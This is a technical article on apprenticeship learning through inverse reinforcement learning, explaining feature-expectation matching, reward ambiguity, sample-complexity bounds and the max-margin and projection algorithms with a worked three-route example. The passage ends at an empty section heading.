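# Apprenticeship learning: performance guarantees without recovering the expert's reward

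## The setting: an expert, an unknown reward and known features

In apprenticeship learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner watches an expert perform a task and then learns to perform it nearly as well. Performance is measured by the reward the expert is trying to earn, which nobody has written down and which the learner never has to identify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem the way textbooks still teach it.

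Planning algorithms need a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, and for many tasks no one can supply one. A driver on a highway trades speed against a safe following distance, keeps away from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently say how much weight each consideration should get. Engineers usually adjust a reward by hand until the behavior looks right, but showing someone how to drive is much easier than specifying a reward for driving.

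*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides learning from demonstrations into two approaches. Behavioral cloning copies the expert's actions directly. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) formally introduced in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tries to infer the objective behind the actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using the example of a robot that must cross a city after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy repeats the expert's turns and can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has learned what the routes had in common, such as high speed limits and few stop signs, can choose sensible roads elsewhere. Apprenticeship learning uses methods from inverse reinforcement learning, but it only needs to produce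 a good policy, and any reward it computes along the way is a by-product.

### A decision problem with the reward left out

The usual model of acting step by step under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. An MDP without a reward function, written MDP\R, fully describes how the environment behaves but does not specify which outcomes are worth having.

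A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Following π produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, and the return of that sequence is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. Discounting by γ makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, no return exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the random start, the random transitions and any randomness in the policy.

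A mixed policy draws one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. If it draws π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its expected return is λ times that of π₁ plus 1−λ times that of π₂. If the learner instead drew a policy again at every step, it could reach states that neither policy reaches alone, and this formula would fail in general.

### Features, linear rewards and the value formula

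The learner does not know the reward, but it does know what the reward depends on. A vector φ(s) of k features, each between 0 and 1, describes every state. In the driving simulator of Abbeel and Ng there were 15: five recorded the car's lane (counting the strips off the road on either side as lanes) and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in that lane. The central assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features,

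R*(s) = w*·φ(s) = w*₁φ₁(s) + … + w*ₖφₖ(s),

where the weights w* are unknown and their absolute values add up to at most 1. That bound keeps every reward between −1 and 1. All rewards of this form together make up the linear reward class.

How strong the assumption is depends on the features. Any reward function satisfies it if every state has its own feature, but with only a few features, whether it holds depends heavily on having chosen the right ones.

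The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the expected discounted sums of the features when the learner follows it:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

This is a vector with k entries. Substituting the linear reward into the expected return gives

E[ Σ γᵗR*(sₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ w*·φ(sₜ) ] = w*·E[ Σ γᵗφ(sₜ) ] = w*·μ(π).

The first equality writes out the reward. The second follows from linearity of expectation, because the weights are constants, the same at every step and in every random run, and so can be moved outside the sum and the average. What remains inside the brackets depends on the policy and the environment, not on the reward. So k numbers are enough to determine a policy's value for every choice of weights, however long and random its behavior is.

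In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use the most general version of this separation. For each policy, they list the discounted probability of every possible transition. This list is called the occupancy measure, and its dot product with the list of all rewards is the expected return. Feature expectations are a compressed occupancy measure, with k entries instead of one per transition. As long as the reward is linear in the features, the compression keeps everything needed to compute the expected return.

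The mixture above has feature expectations λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂), the same weighted average that applies to returns. A learner that holds several policies can therefore reach any weighted average of their feature expectations by picking one policy at random, using the weights as probabilities.

Each entry of μ(π) lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ normalizes it to between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no feature, the normalized entry is the share of time the feature is present, with earlier time weighted more heavily.

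### What the learner has and what it lacks

The learner knows the MDP\R and the feature map φ, but not the reward weights w*. It also has a set of expert trajectories, whose starting states are drawn from the MDP\R's starting-state distribution, and a planner that finds an optimal policy for any reward function it is given.

Knowing the transition probabilities is a strong assumption. Abbeel and Ng ask how many times an expert must demonstrate a task before a learner can perform it. In their gridworld experiments, the learner already knows how the environment responds to actions, so it does not use the demonstrations to find this out, and it can try out as many rewards as it likes without asking the expert for anything more. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) starts from much the same setting, with an MDP\R, a matrix of features and the expert's feature expectations. The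 task is to find a policy that comes close to the expert on the unknown reward.

The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, from the trajectories by summing the discounted features along each one and averaging the sums. The definition of μ_E sums over infinitely many steps, but demonstrations are finite. Discounting limits the resulting error, since stopping after H steps changes each entry by at most γᴴ/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, about 690 steps bring this below 0.1, when an entry can be as large as 100. The driving demonstrations lasted two minutes, or 1,200 steps.

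The setup so far does not require a perfect expert. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert tries to maximize R* but may not succeed, and the value formula holds for any policy.

### Why behavior does not identify the reward

Working out R* from the demonstrations and then handing it to the planner is difficult because a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem "degeneracy". More data from the same environment does not resolve the ambiguity, which remains even when the learner knows the expert's whole policy exactly.

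The simplest example is the zero reward. If the reward is zero in every state, all policies are equally good, so any expert's policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no sequence of experiments can rule out this explanation. They also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. An agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) in its four states behaves exactly like one with rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). This second ambiguity is only a matter of units, so a learner loses nothing by fixing a scale.

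Rewards that differ in substance can also share an optimal policy, and this is the ambiguity that no choice of units removes. Amin and Singh restate the theorem of Ng and Russell on exactly which rewards do so. Write R as a vector with one entry per state, P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π for the matrix under the expert's policy. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

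(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state when the expert's policy runs from there on. The condition therefore requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to successor states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Each such requirement is a linear inequality in R. Together with upper and lower limits on the rewards they cut out a region with flat sides, and the expert's behavior gives no ground for preferring one point of the region to another. This region is the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards consistent with the observed behavior. Identification would mean shrinking it until the remaining rewards agree on every decision of interest.

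These results assume that the expert behaves optimally, and other models of the expert lead to somewhat different conclusions. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the constant-reward example makes the problem look worse than it is. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly, a constant reward would produce purely random behavior, so it cannot explain an expert with visible preferences. For maximum-entropy experts, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recover the reward up to a constant, but they need demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Amin and Singh can identify an optimal expert's reward from a small number of environments if the learner chooses them. Adding experts does not always help, since *Identifiability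 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that in MDPs with exogenous variables, no number of experts identifies the reward. In apprenticeship learning, the learner typically watches one expert in one environment, so the reward remains ambiguous.

### The gap to the expert and regret

Two measures of the learner's shortfall are easy to confuse. The gap to the expert is the expert's expected return minus the learner's, both under the true reward. Regret is the best achievable expected return minus the learner's, again under the true reward. Writing V(π) for w*·μ(π), V* for the largest value any policy attains, and π_E for the expert's policy,

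V* − V(π) = [V* − V(π_E)] + [V(π_E) − V(π)].

The learner's regret is the expert's regret plus the gap. The expert's regret is never negative, but the gap can be, because a learner may outperform an imperfect expert. The learner's regret equals the gap only when the expert is optimal. A small gap therefore means good performance only if the expert performs well. For example, a learner that perfectly matches a poor driver has a gap of zero but drives poorly.

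### Three routes

For example, suppose a vehicle chooses among three routes, and two features describe whether it is moving at a reasonable speed and whether it is well clear of pedestrians. Route A is fast and crowded throughout, so its normalized feature expectations are (1, 0). Route B is slow and empty throughout, which gives (0, 1). On Route C, each feature is present 60% of the discounted time, which gives (0.6, 0.6). The expert takes Route C.

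We fix the scale by requiring the two weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, so w₂ = 1 − w₁. By the value formula, route A is worth w₁, route B is worth 1 − w₁, and route C is worth 0.6w₁ + 0.6(1 − w₁) = 0.6 whatever the weights.

| Route | Normalized feature expectations | Value at w₁ = 0.4 | at w₁ = 0.5 | at w₁ = 0.6 | at w₁ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
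| B | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Route C is at least as good as A when w₁ ≤ 0.6, and at least as good as B when 1 − w₁ ≤ 0.6, which means w₁ ≥ 0.4. Every w₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore makes the expert's choice optimal, and more trips along route C would not narrow this interval.

Without the fixed scale, the feasible set is a wedge in the plane of weights, made up of all pairs in which neither weight is more than one and a half times the other. The zero reward is at the tip of the wedge. Rescaling a reward moves it along a ray from the tip, and rewards that weigh speed against pedestrians differently lie on different rays. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 excludes the zero reward and keeps one point on each ray, which leaves the interval.

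Not every reward in the interval is safe to plan with. Suppose the learner settles on w₁ = 0.6. Routes A and C then tie, and a planner may well return A. If the true weight is 0.4, A is worth only 0.4 while the expert's route is worth 0.6, so the learner falls short by 0.2 even though its reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that an optimal expert's behavior determines the set of optimal policies only if the expert displays every optimal action, and an expert who always takes C displays only one action.

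The two measures of shortfall also differ in this example. Suppose the true w₁ is 0.7, which is outside the interval, so the expert is wrong to take C. The expert's regret is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. A learner that takes C has a gap of zero and a regret of 0.1. A learner that takes A has a gap of −0.1 and no regret, and a learner that takes B has a gap of 0.3 and a regret of 0.4.

Whether the width of the interval matters depends on the learner's purpose. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes a reward-learning objective, for people interested mainly in the reward itself, from an apprenticeship-learning objective, which requires only a policy that performs well in the MDP. Under the reward-learning objective, an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 still has to be narrowed. The width would also matter if route C closed, since Lazzati and Metelli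 (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, warn that rewards that explain the same behavior may lead to different policies in new settings. If the routes stay open and only performance counts, a learner choosing among these three routes can simply take C. In a large MDP, however, it has seen the expert act in only a few states and has to plan for the rest while the weights are still undetermined. Can it perform well there without narrowing the interval?

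## Why matching feature expectations bounds the gap under every reward in the class

A policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's earns nearly the expert's return under every reward in the linear class. The true reward is in this class, so the learner can perform nearly as well as the expert without knowing which reward it is.

### The inequality

Suppose the learner has a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖x‖₂ stands for the Euclidean length √(x₁² + … + xₖ²). Take any weight vector w whose absolute values add up to at most 1, or ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 for short. Abbeel and Ng bound the difference between the two returns in one line:

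|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1·ε = ε.

The left-hand side is the absolute value of the gap to the expert, by the value formula. The equality combines the two dot products into one. The next step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds because a dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The last step needs ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, which follows from ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 because squaring |w₁| + … + |wₖ| gives w₁² + … + wₖ² plus cross terms that are never negative.

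The tolerance ε has the same units as a return, so with γ = 0.99, ε = 5 corresponds to a gap of 0.05 when returns are multiplied by 1 − γ to normalize them.

The proof doesn't assume the expert is optimal or depend on the size of the state space. The guarantee is an average over starting states, because μ is, so a learner that matches the expert could still do worse from some starting states and better from others. Gammelli and colleagues rule this out with a stronger requirement, that the match hold from every starting state separately.

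### One policy for every reward

The inequality guarantees that a single policy comes within ε of the expert for every reward in the class, so the learner can look for that policy without first settling on a reward. The optimal policy for a given reward is at least as good as the expert's, but it can differ from one reward to another, so a learner that does not know the reward cannot tell which optimal policy to use. Looking for the single policy avoids the failure in the three-route example, where the learner planned with w₁ = 0.6 while the true weight was 0.4.

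In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) assume only that the true cost (a reward with its sign reversed) belongs to some known class. They define apprenticeship learning as finding a single policy that does at least as well as the expert under every cost in that class.

The expert's own policy matches the expert's feature expectations exactly, so an exact match always exists. The learner cannot copy that policy from a few demonstrations, but it can compute the feature expectations of any candidate policy and compare them with the expert's. The max-margin and projection algorithms use these comparisons to choose which policy to try next.

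Matching feature expectations does not resolve the ambiguity in the reward (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that the policy is ambiguous too, since many policies can share the same feature expectations. They choose the most random distribution over paths that still matches the expert's feature expectations. The performance guarantee holds for any matching policy, even one that rarely chooses the same action as the expert.

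For example, consider a mixed policy in the three-route problem that takes route C with probability 0.75, route A with probability 0.13 and route B with probability 0.12. Its normalized feature expectations are

0.75·(0.6, 0.6) + 0.13·(1, 0) + 0.12·(0, 1) = (0.58, 0.57).

The expert, who always takes C, is at (0.6, 0.6). The mismatch is (0.02, 0.03), with length √(0.02² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.036, so the inequality limits the gap to at most 0.036. Under w = (0.5, 0.5) the actual gap is 0.5·0.02 + 0.5·0.03 = 0.025. The table compares this mixture with route A, the route the learner's planner returned when it picked a reward first.

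| | Mixture at (0.58, 0.57) | Route A at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch μ_E − μ(π) | (0.02, 0.03) | (−0.4, 0.6) |
| Euclidean length of the mismatch | 0.036 | 0.721 |
| Gap at w = (0.6, 0.4) | 0.024 | 0 |
| Gap at w = (0.5, 0.5) | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Gap at w = (0.4, 0.6) | 0.026 | 0.2 |
| Gap at w = (0, 1) | 0.03 | 0.6 |

The mixture takes a different route from the expert on a quarter of its trips, but it earns almost as much as the expert under any of these rewards. Route A matches the expert at w = (0.6, 0.4) but falls far short when the reward depends only on distance from pedestrians.

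### The worst reward in the class

Let x = μ_E − μ(π) be the mismatch in feature expectations, and suppose the class contains every weight vector w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, for some norm. The largest gap under any reward in the class is then the maximum of w·x over this ball of weights, which is called the dual norm of x.

For the Euclidean ball, the dual norm is also the Euclidean norm. The maximum of w·x is ‖x‖₂, reached when w = x/‖x‖₂, the unit vector in the direction of the mismatch x. Ho and colleagues use this to rewrite feature matching as minimizing the worst gap over the Euclidean ball.

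For the ball ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the dual norm is ‖x‖_∞, the largest absolute entry of x. The reward with the largest gap puts all its weight on the feature with the largest mismatch. In the example, that reward is w = (0, 1), with a gap of 0.03. The Euclidean ball contains a reward with a larger gap of 0.036, at about w = (0.555, 0.832), but these weights add up to 1.39, so it lies outside the class. Abbeel and Ng assume ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 for the true weights but match in Euclidean length, which is stricter than the class requires. With k features, the Euclidean length can be up to √k times the largest absolute entry, or 3.9 times for k = 15.

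The dual norm can be used to check Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments, for which they never specified a true reward. They therefore could not report a gap, but they listed values for six of the fifteen features for both the demonstration and the learned driver. When the demonstrator drove considerately, the largest mismatch among the six was 0.04, because the demonstrator spent 13% of the time in the left lane and the learned driver 9%. When the demonstrator tried to hit other cars, the largest mismatch was 0.15, because the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned driver 32%. Under a reward given only for being in the middle lane, the learned driver would fall 0.15 short of the demonstration on the normalized scale. Their conclusion that the algorithm mimicked every style "qualitatively" might therefore suggest a closer match than it achieved.

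Matching is necessary as well as sufficient, because some reward in the ball attains the maximum. If the dual norm of the mismatch exceeds ε, the learner falls more than ε behind the expert under that reward. Ziebart and colleagues credit Abbeel and Ng with showing that matching is "both necessary and sufficient" for performing as well as the agent when its reward is linear in the features. Strictly, it is necessary only for a guarantee over the whole ball, since a learner can do well without it by luck. For example, Route B is a poor match, but if w₁ happens to be 0.4, it has the same value as the expert's route.

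Assuming that the expert is optimal reduces the set of rewards a learner must consider, but the learner still has to match the expert's feature expectations to guarantee that it never does worse. In the three-route problem, the assumption restricts w₁ to between 0.4 and 0.6. No policy can beat an optimal expert, so a policy that never does worse must have a gap of exactly zero throughout this interval. This means w₁x₁ + (1 − w₁)x₂ = 0 for every w₁ in the interval, which is true only if x₁ = x₂ = 0. The assumption does reduce the worst-case gap from a mismatch, which for route A falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

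The same reasoning works for rewards that are not weighted sums of a few features. *f-IRL* (2020) describes integral probability metrics, which measure the distance between two distributions over states as the largest difference in average value across a chosen set of functions. If that set is the reward class, the distance is the worst gap on the normalized scale. If the class contains all functions between −1 and 1, the distance is the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences in discounted time spent there. The learner would then have to match the expert in every state, whereas a class built on k features requires matching only k numbers.

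### How many demonstrations the estimate takes

The learner has only an estimate μ̂_E of the expert's true feature expectations μ_E, computed from m expert trajectories. Abbeel and Ng therefore split the tolerance ε, allowing ε/2 for the error in the estimate and ε/2 for the distance between the estimate and the feature expectations of the learner's policy. By the triangle inequality, the policy's feature expectations are then within ε of μ_E.

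For one trajectory, the normalized discounted sum of feature i is a number between 0 and 1, and the trajectories are independent of one another. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m such numbers can stray from its expected value. Writing μᵢ for the i-th entry of μ_E,

P( (1−γ)|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| > τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m).

This bound applies to a single feature. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the k features deviates by more than τ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m). This step does not require the features to be independent.

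If every entry of the estimate is within ε/(2√k) of the truth, the Euclidean error is at most √k times as large, which is ε/2. Abbeel and Ng therefore set τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k). Requiring the failure probability 2k exp(−2τ²m) to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/(2τ²)) · log(2k/δ) = 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ),

with the natural logarithm. With that many demonstrations, and with probability at least 1−δ, the learner's return is within ε of the expert's under all rewards in the class at once. The δ pays only for unrepresentative demonstrations. Once the estimate is good, it is good for every reward, so a larger set of possible weights adds no further chance of failure.

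If k = 15, the normalized tolerance ε(1−γ) is 0.05 and δ = 0.05, then 2k/0.05² = 12,000 and log(2k/δ) = log(600) ≈ 6.4, so m is about 77,000 demonstrations. At two minutes each, they would take more than a hundred days of continuous driving. Abbeel and Ng gave their learner a single two-minute demonstration of each driving style.

Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiments show a similar discrepancy. With 64 features, the formula requires about 400,000 trajectories at the same tolerance, but a few were enough to bring performance close to the expert's. This comparison somewhat overstates the learner's performance, because they scored the best policy in the set the algorithm returned, and identifying that policy requires knowing the true reward. But this can hardly explain a factor of many thousands.

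Much of the excess comes from the proof. The √k in τ, which becomes a factor of k in m, is there only because the argument runs through Euclidean length. For weights with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 the largest entry of the mismatch is what counts, and a learner that minimizes this entry directly can do with

m ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ),

or about 5,100 trajectories in the driving example. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a theorem with this dependence on k for their own algorithm and believe that the analysis carries over to Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. Their version needs a tolerance at most a third as large, which multiplies the number by nine and brings it to about 46,000 here, so for 15 features the saving is modest. It grows with k, which now appears only inside the logarithm. Ziebart and colleagues state the same logarithmic dependence for the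 error in the feature expectations.

Hoeffding's inequality also allows for more variation between the expert's trajectories than real drives are likely to have. In the worst case, a feature is present throughout half of the trajectories and absent throughout the other half, which gives the normalized sum a standard deviation of 0.5. A real drive passes many cars, so its sum averages over many similar situations. If the standard deviation between drives were 0.05, the number of drives needed for a given accuracy would fall roughly a hundredfold. Finally, the bound has to hold for the reward that maximizes the effect of the estimation errors, whereas the gridworld experiments drew their rewards at random. I expect most of the remaining difference to come from these two sources, though no experiment here separates them.

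The formula does not include the number of states. The gridworld had 16,384 states, and a grid a hundred times larger with the same 64 features would have the same bound. The complexity of the expert's policy doesn't matter either, because the learner needs only k averages from the expert. A method that copies actions has to see the expert in each state or guess, and in the gridworld such a method needed far more trajectories. But this advantage depends on having few features, and Abbeel and Ng's learner needed even fewer demonstrations when they told it which features had non-zero weight.

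In every version of the bound, m grows with 1/ε², so halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations. Equivalently, the gap shrinks as m^(−1/2). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rate slow and prove a rate of 1/m for a version of the problem in which the learner earns a bonus for acting randomly. Their rate applies to the squared error in the reward weights and to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories, measured relative to the best that the reward class allows. The standard way of turning such a divergence into a difference in expected return takes a square root, which leads back to m^(−1/2), so the faster rate does not by itself mean that the gap to the expert closes faster.

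### Almost as well, and almost as badly

The inequality bounds the absolute value of the gap, so it limits how much better the learner can do than the expert, as well as how much worse. Syed and Schapire observe that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". If the true w₁ in the three-route problem is 0.7, the expert's choice of C has a regret of 0.1. The mixture at (0.58, 0.57) falls 0.023 short of the expert, so its regret is 0.123. Matching the expert more closely would reduce the regret only to 0.1.

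Syed and Schapire showed in a driving simulator that the guarantee can hold even when the learned driving is terrible. Their expert drove at the lowest speed and tried to hit cars and leave the road, averaging 2.23 collisions per second. The projection algorithm produced a driver with the same speed, collision rate and rate of leaving the road.

The guarantee also limits how far the learner can outperform the expert, because the reward class is symmetric. If it contains the weights w, it also contains −w, which penalizes whatever w rewards. A policy that beats the expert by more than ε under w therefore falls more than ε behind under −w. A learner that must avoid falling that far behind under either reward has to stay close to the expert, even when the expert keeps crashing, because the true reward might favor crashes. Knowing the sign of each weight rules out −w, and Syed and Schapire's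 algorithm uses this knowledge to do better than a poor expert.

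## The max-margin and projection algorithms

The guarantee covers any policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, but the learner still has to find one. Abbeel and Ng's gridworld has 16,384 states with four actions in each, which gives 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ deterministic policies. Their two algorithms avoid searching through these policies by solving a series of ordinary planning problems, each with a different reward, and then mixing the resulting policies.

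### The max-margin loop

The learner starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. Write μⱼ for the feature expectations of policy j on the list, and suppose for now that the learner knows μ_E exactly. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute t = max min w·(μ_E − μⱼ), where the minimum is over the policies on the list and the maximum is over weight vectors with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Keep the w that attains the maximum.
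2. If t ≤ ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, plan with the reward w·φ, add the optimal policy to the list, compute its feature expectations and go back to step 1.

For a fixed w, the minimum is the expert's lead over the best listed policy under w. Maximizing over w selects the reward that makes this lead largest. The planner finds the best policy for that reward, which removes the expert's lead under it. The algorithm then searches for another reward under which the expert still outperforms every listed policy.

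The table shows the loop on the three routes, starting from route A. The expert takes route C, at (0.6, 0.6).

| Round | Routes on the list | Weights w | Margin t | Values of A, B and C under w | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−0.555, 0.832) | 0.721 | −0.555, 0.832, 0.166 | B |
| 2 | A, B | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.141 | 0.707, 0.707, 0.849 | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | none needed | 0 | | stop |

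In round 1 the only difference vector is μ_E − μ_A = (−0.4, 0.6). Dividing it by its length, 0.721, gives w. The speed weight in w is negative because route A is faster than the expert's route, even though every non-zero reward that explains the expert's choice gives speed a positive weight.

Planning with these weights produces route B, which is as far from the expert as route A. But a mixture that takes each route half the time has feature expectations (0.5, 0.5), only 0.141 from the expert.

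The learner has to compare the expert with every policy in the list, not just the latest one. If it compared the expert only with route B in round 2, the difference vector would be (0.6, −0.4), and the planner would return route A. If it then compared the expert only with A, the planner would return B again, and the learner would alternate between the two forever without trying C.

### Why the margin is a distance

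The margin t equals the Euclidean distance from μ_E to the convex hull of the listed policies' feature expectations, which is the set of points that mixtures of those policies can reach. Let p be the point of the hull closest to μ_E, and let w be the unit vector pointing from p to μ_E. No point of the hull lies further along w than p, because moving from p towards such a point would reduce the distance to μ_E. Under w, the expert therefore leads every listed policy by at least ‖μ_E − p‖. No other unit vector gives a larger margin, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expert's lead over the mixture at p is at most ‖μ_E − p‖.

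When t ≤ ε, some mixture of the listed policies lies within ε of the expert, so the stopping test checks the condition required for the guarantee.

Step 1 is also the optimization problem behind support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two groups of points with the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between them. Abbeel and Ng give the expert's point the label 1 and the policies' points the label −1. The vector w is then the unit vector perpendicular to the separating hyperplane, and any SVM solver can find it. Gupta (2026) explains in *Guarded Block Transfers for Polytope Distance* that training an SVM on separable data amounts to finding the closest points of the two groups' convex hulls. Abbeel and Ng's t is the full distance between the hulls, which is twice the conventional SVM margin because that margin is measured from the hyperplane to the nearest point.

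The constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 makes step 1 a quadratic program. Using ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 instead would make it a linear program, and t would measure distance by the largest entry of the mismatch, the appropriate measure for the reward class.

### The projection version

The projection algorithm needs no quadratic programming or SVM solver. Instead of the whole hull, the learner keeps one point μ̄, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. In each round it plans with the weights w = μ_E − μ̄ and obtains a policy with feature expectations μ_new. It then moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ_new:

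μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ_new − μ̄), with λ = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖².

The distance t is now ‖μ_E − μ̄‖, and the stopping test is the same. Each update takes a few dot products. If λ is between 0 and 1, the new μ̄ is the feature expectation vector of a mixed policy that follows the old mixture with probability 1−λ and the new policy with probability λ.

Both algorithms take the same steps on the three routes, but they differ for an expert who takes route C on 75% of trips, A on 13% and B on 12%, with feature expectations (0.58, 0.57). Starting from A, both algorithms add B, which reduces the distance to the expert's point from 0.708 to 0.106, and then add C. The max-margin algorithm then finishes, because the hull of all three routes contains the expert's point. The projection algorithm can only move along the line from its current point to C, which passes 0.0053 from the expert's point.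 It plans again, gets route A a second time, and reduces the distance to 0.0010. It keeps correcting the proportions, solving a full planning problem for each correction, whereas the max-margin algorithm sets all the proportions at once.

### The inferred reward as a classifier

Abbeel and Ng call step 1 an inverse reinforcement learning step, in which the learner tries to guess the expert's reward, but their argument doesn't require the guess to be right. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes w as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far. The planner then finds a policy that the classifier would label as the expert. He considers both names reasonable because the classifier is meant to converge towards a reward for successful human-like performance.

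In the early rounds, the weights are more accurately described as a classifier. The weights (−0.555, 0.832) correctly separate route C from route A but misrepresent what the expert values. The equal weights in round 2 are one of the rewards that make the expert's choice optimal. The true weight on speed could still be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 of the total, and the learner stops without narrowing this range. It has found a policy that no linear classifier can distinguish from the expert's, so the remaining uncertainty about the reward does not affect its performance.

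Christiano also describes the procedure as a game between the classifier and the planner. If each responds only to the other's last move, they can cycle, as with routes A and B above. Other strategies for this game, such as multiplicative weights, lead to different algorithms.

He adds that the method will never perform better than the expert and will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of the final mixture, up to ε, but a single policy on the list can perform much better than the expert. For example, route A does so when the true weight on speed is 0.7.

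### How many planning problems it takes

The convergence proof follows one step of the projection algorithm. Let d = μ_E − μ̄ be the remaining mismatch and t its length. The planner returns the policy with the highest value under the weights d, and μ_new is that policy's feature expectations. The expert's policy is one of the candidates, so d·μ_new ≥ d·μ_E. Therefore, μ_new is at least t away from μ̄ in the direction of d.

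The new point may also be off to the side, but by no more than its distance from μ_E. That distance is at most D = √k/(1−γ), because both points have k entries between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The line from μ̄ to μ_new therefore makes an angle with d whose tangent is at most D/t. Projecting μ_E onto this line leaves a distance of t times the sine of the angle, so

t_next ≤ t · D/√(D² + t²).

Abbeel and Ng also check that λ is between 0 and 1, so the projected point belongs to a valid mixture. The max-margin algorithm satisfies the same inequality, because it picks the closest point of a hull that contains this mixture. (Their lemma is printed with k/(1−γ) in place of √k/(1−γ), but the proof of their theorem uses the tighter value.)

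As long as t is at least ε, each step multiplies the distance by at most D/√(D² + ε²). The initial distance is at most D, so the learner reaches ε after at most log(D/ε) / log√(1 + ε²/D²) steps. For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x, and the bound becomes

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) ).

The number of states does not appear in it, although each planning problem does get harder as the environment grows.

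The logarithm comes from using the slowest rate of progress, the one at t = ε, for every step. Squaring the one-step inequality and taking reciprocals gives

1/t_next² ≥ 1/t² + 1/D².

Each planning problem thus adds at least 1/D² to 1/t², so D²/ε² = k/((1−γ)²ε²) problems are enough. For the 15 driving features and a normalized tolerance of 0.05, this reduces the bound from about 52,000 planning problems to 6,000, compared with the 30 that Abbeel and Ng ran.

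Part of the remaining discrepancy in the gridworld comes from D. The features record which of 64 regions the agent is in, so exactly one feature is present at a time and the normalized feature expectations always sum to 1. Two such vectors are at most √2 apart, but the proof allows distances up to √64 = 8. Even with D = √2, the bound after 30 planning problems is about 0.25, while the average distances Abbeel and Ng plot over 30 iterations are all below 0.04. The proof assumes that each new policy's feature expectations lie as far to the side as possible, which rarely happens.

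### When no policy can match the expert's numbers

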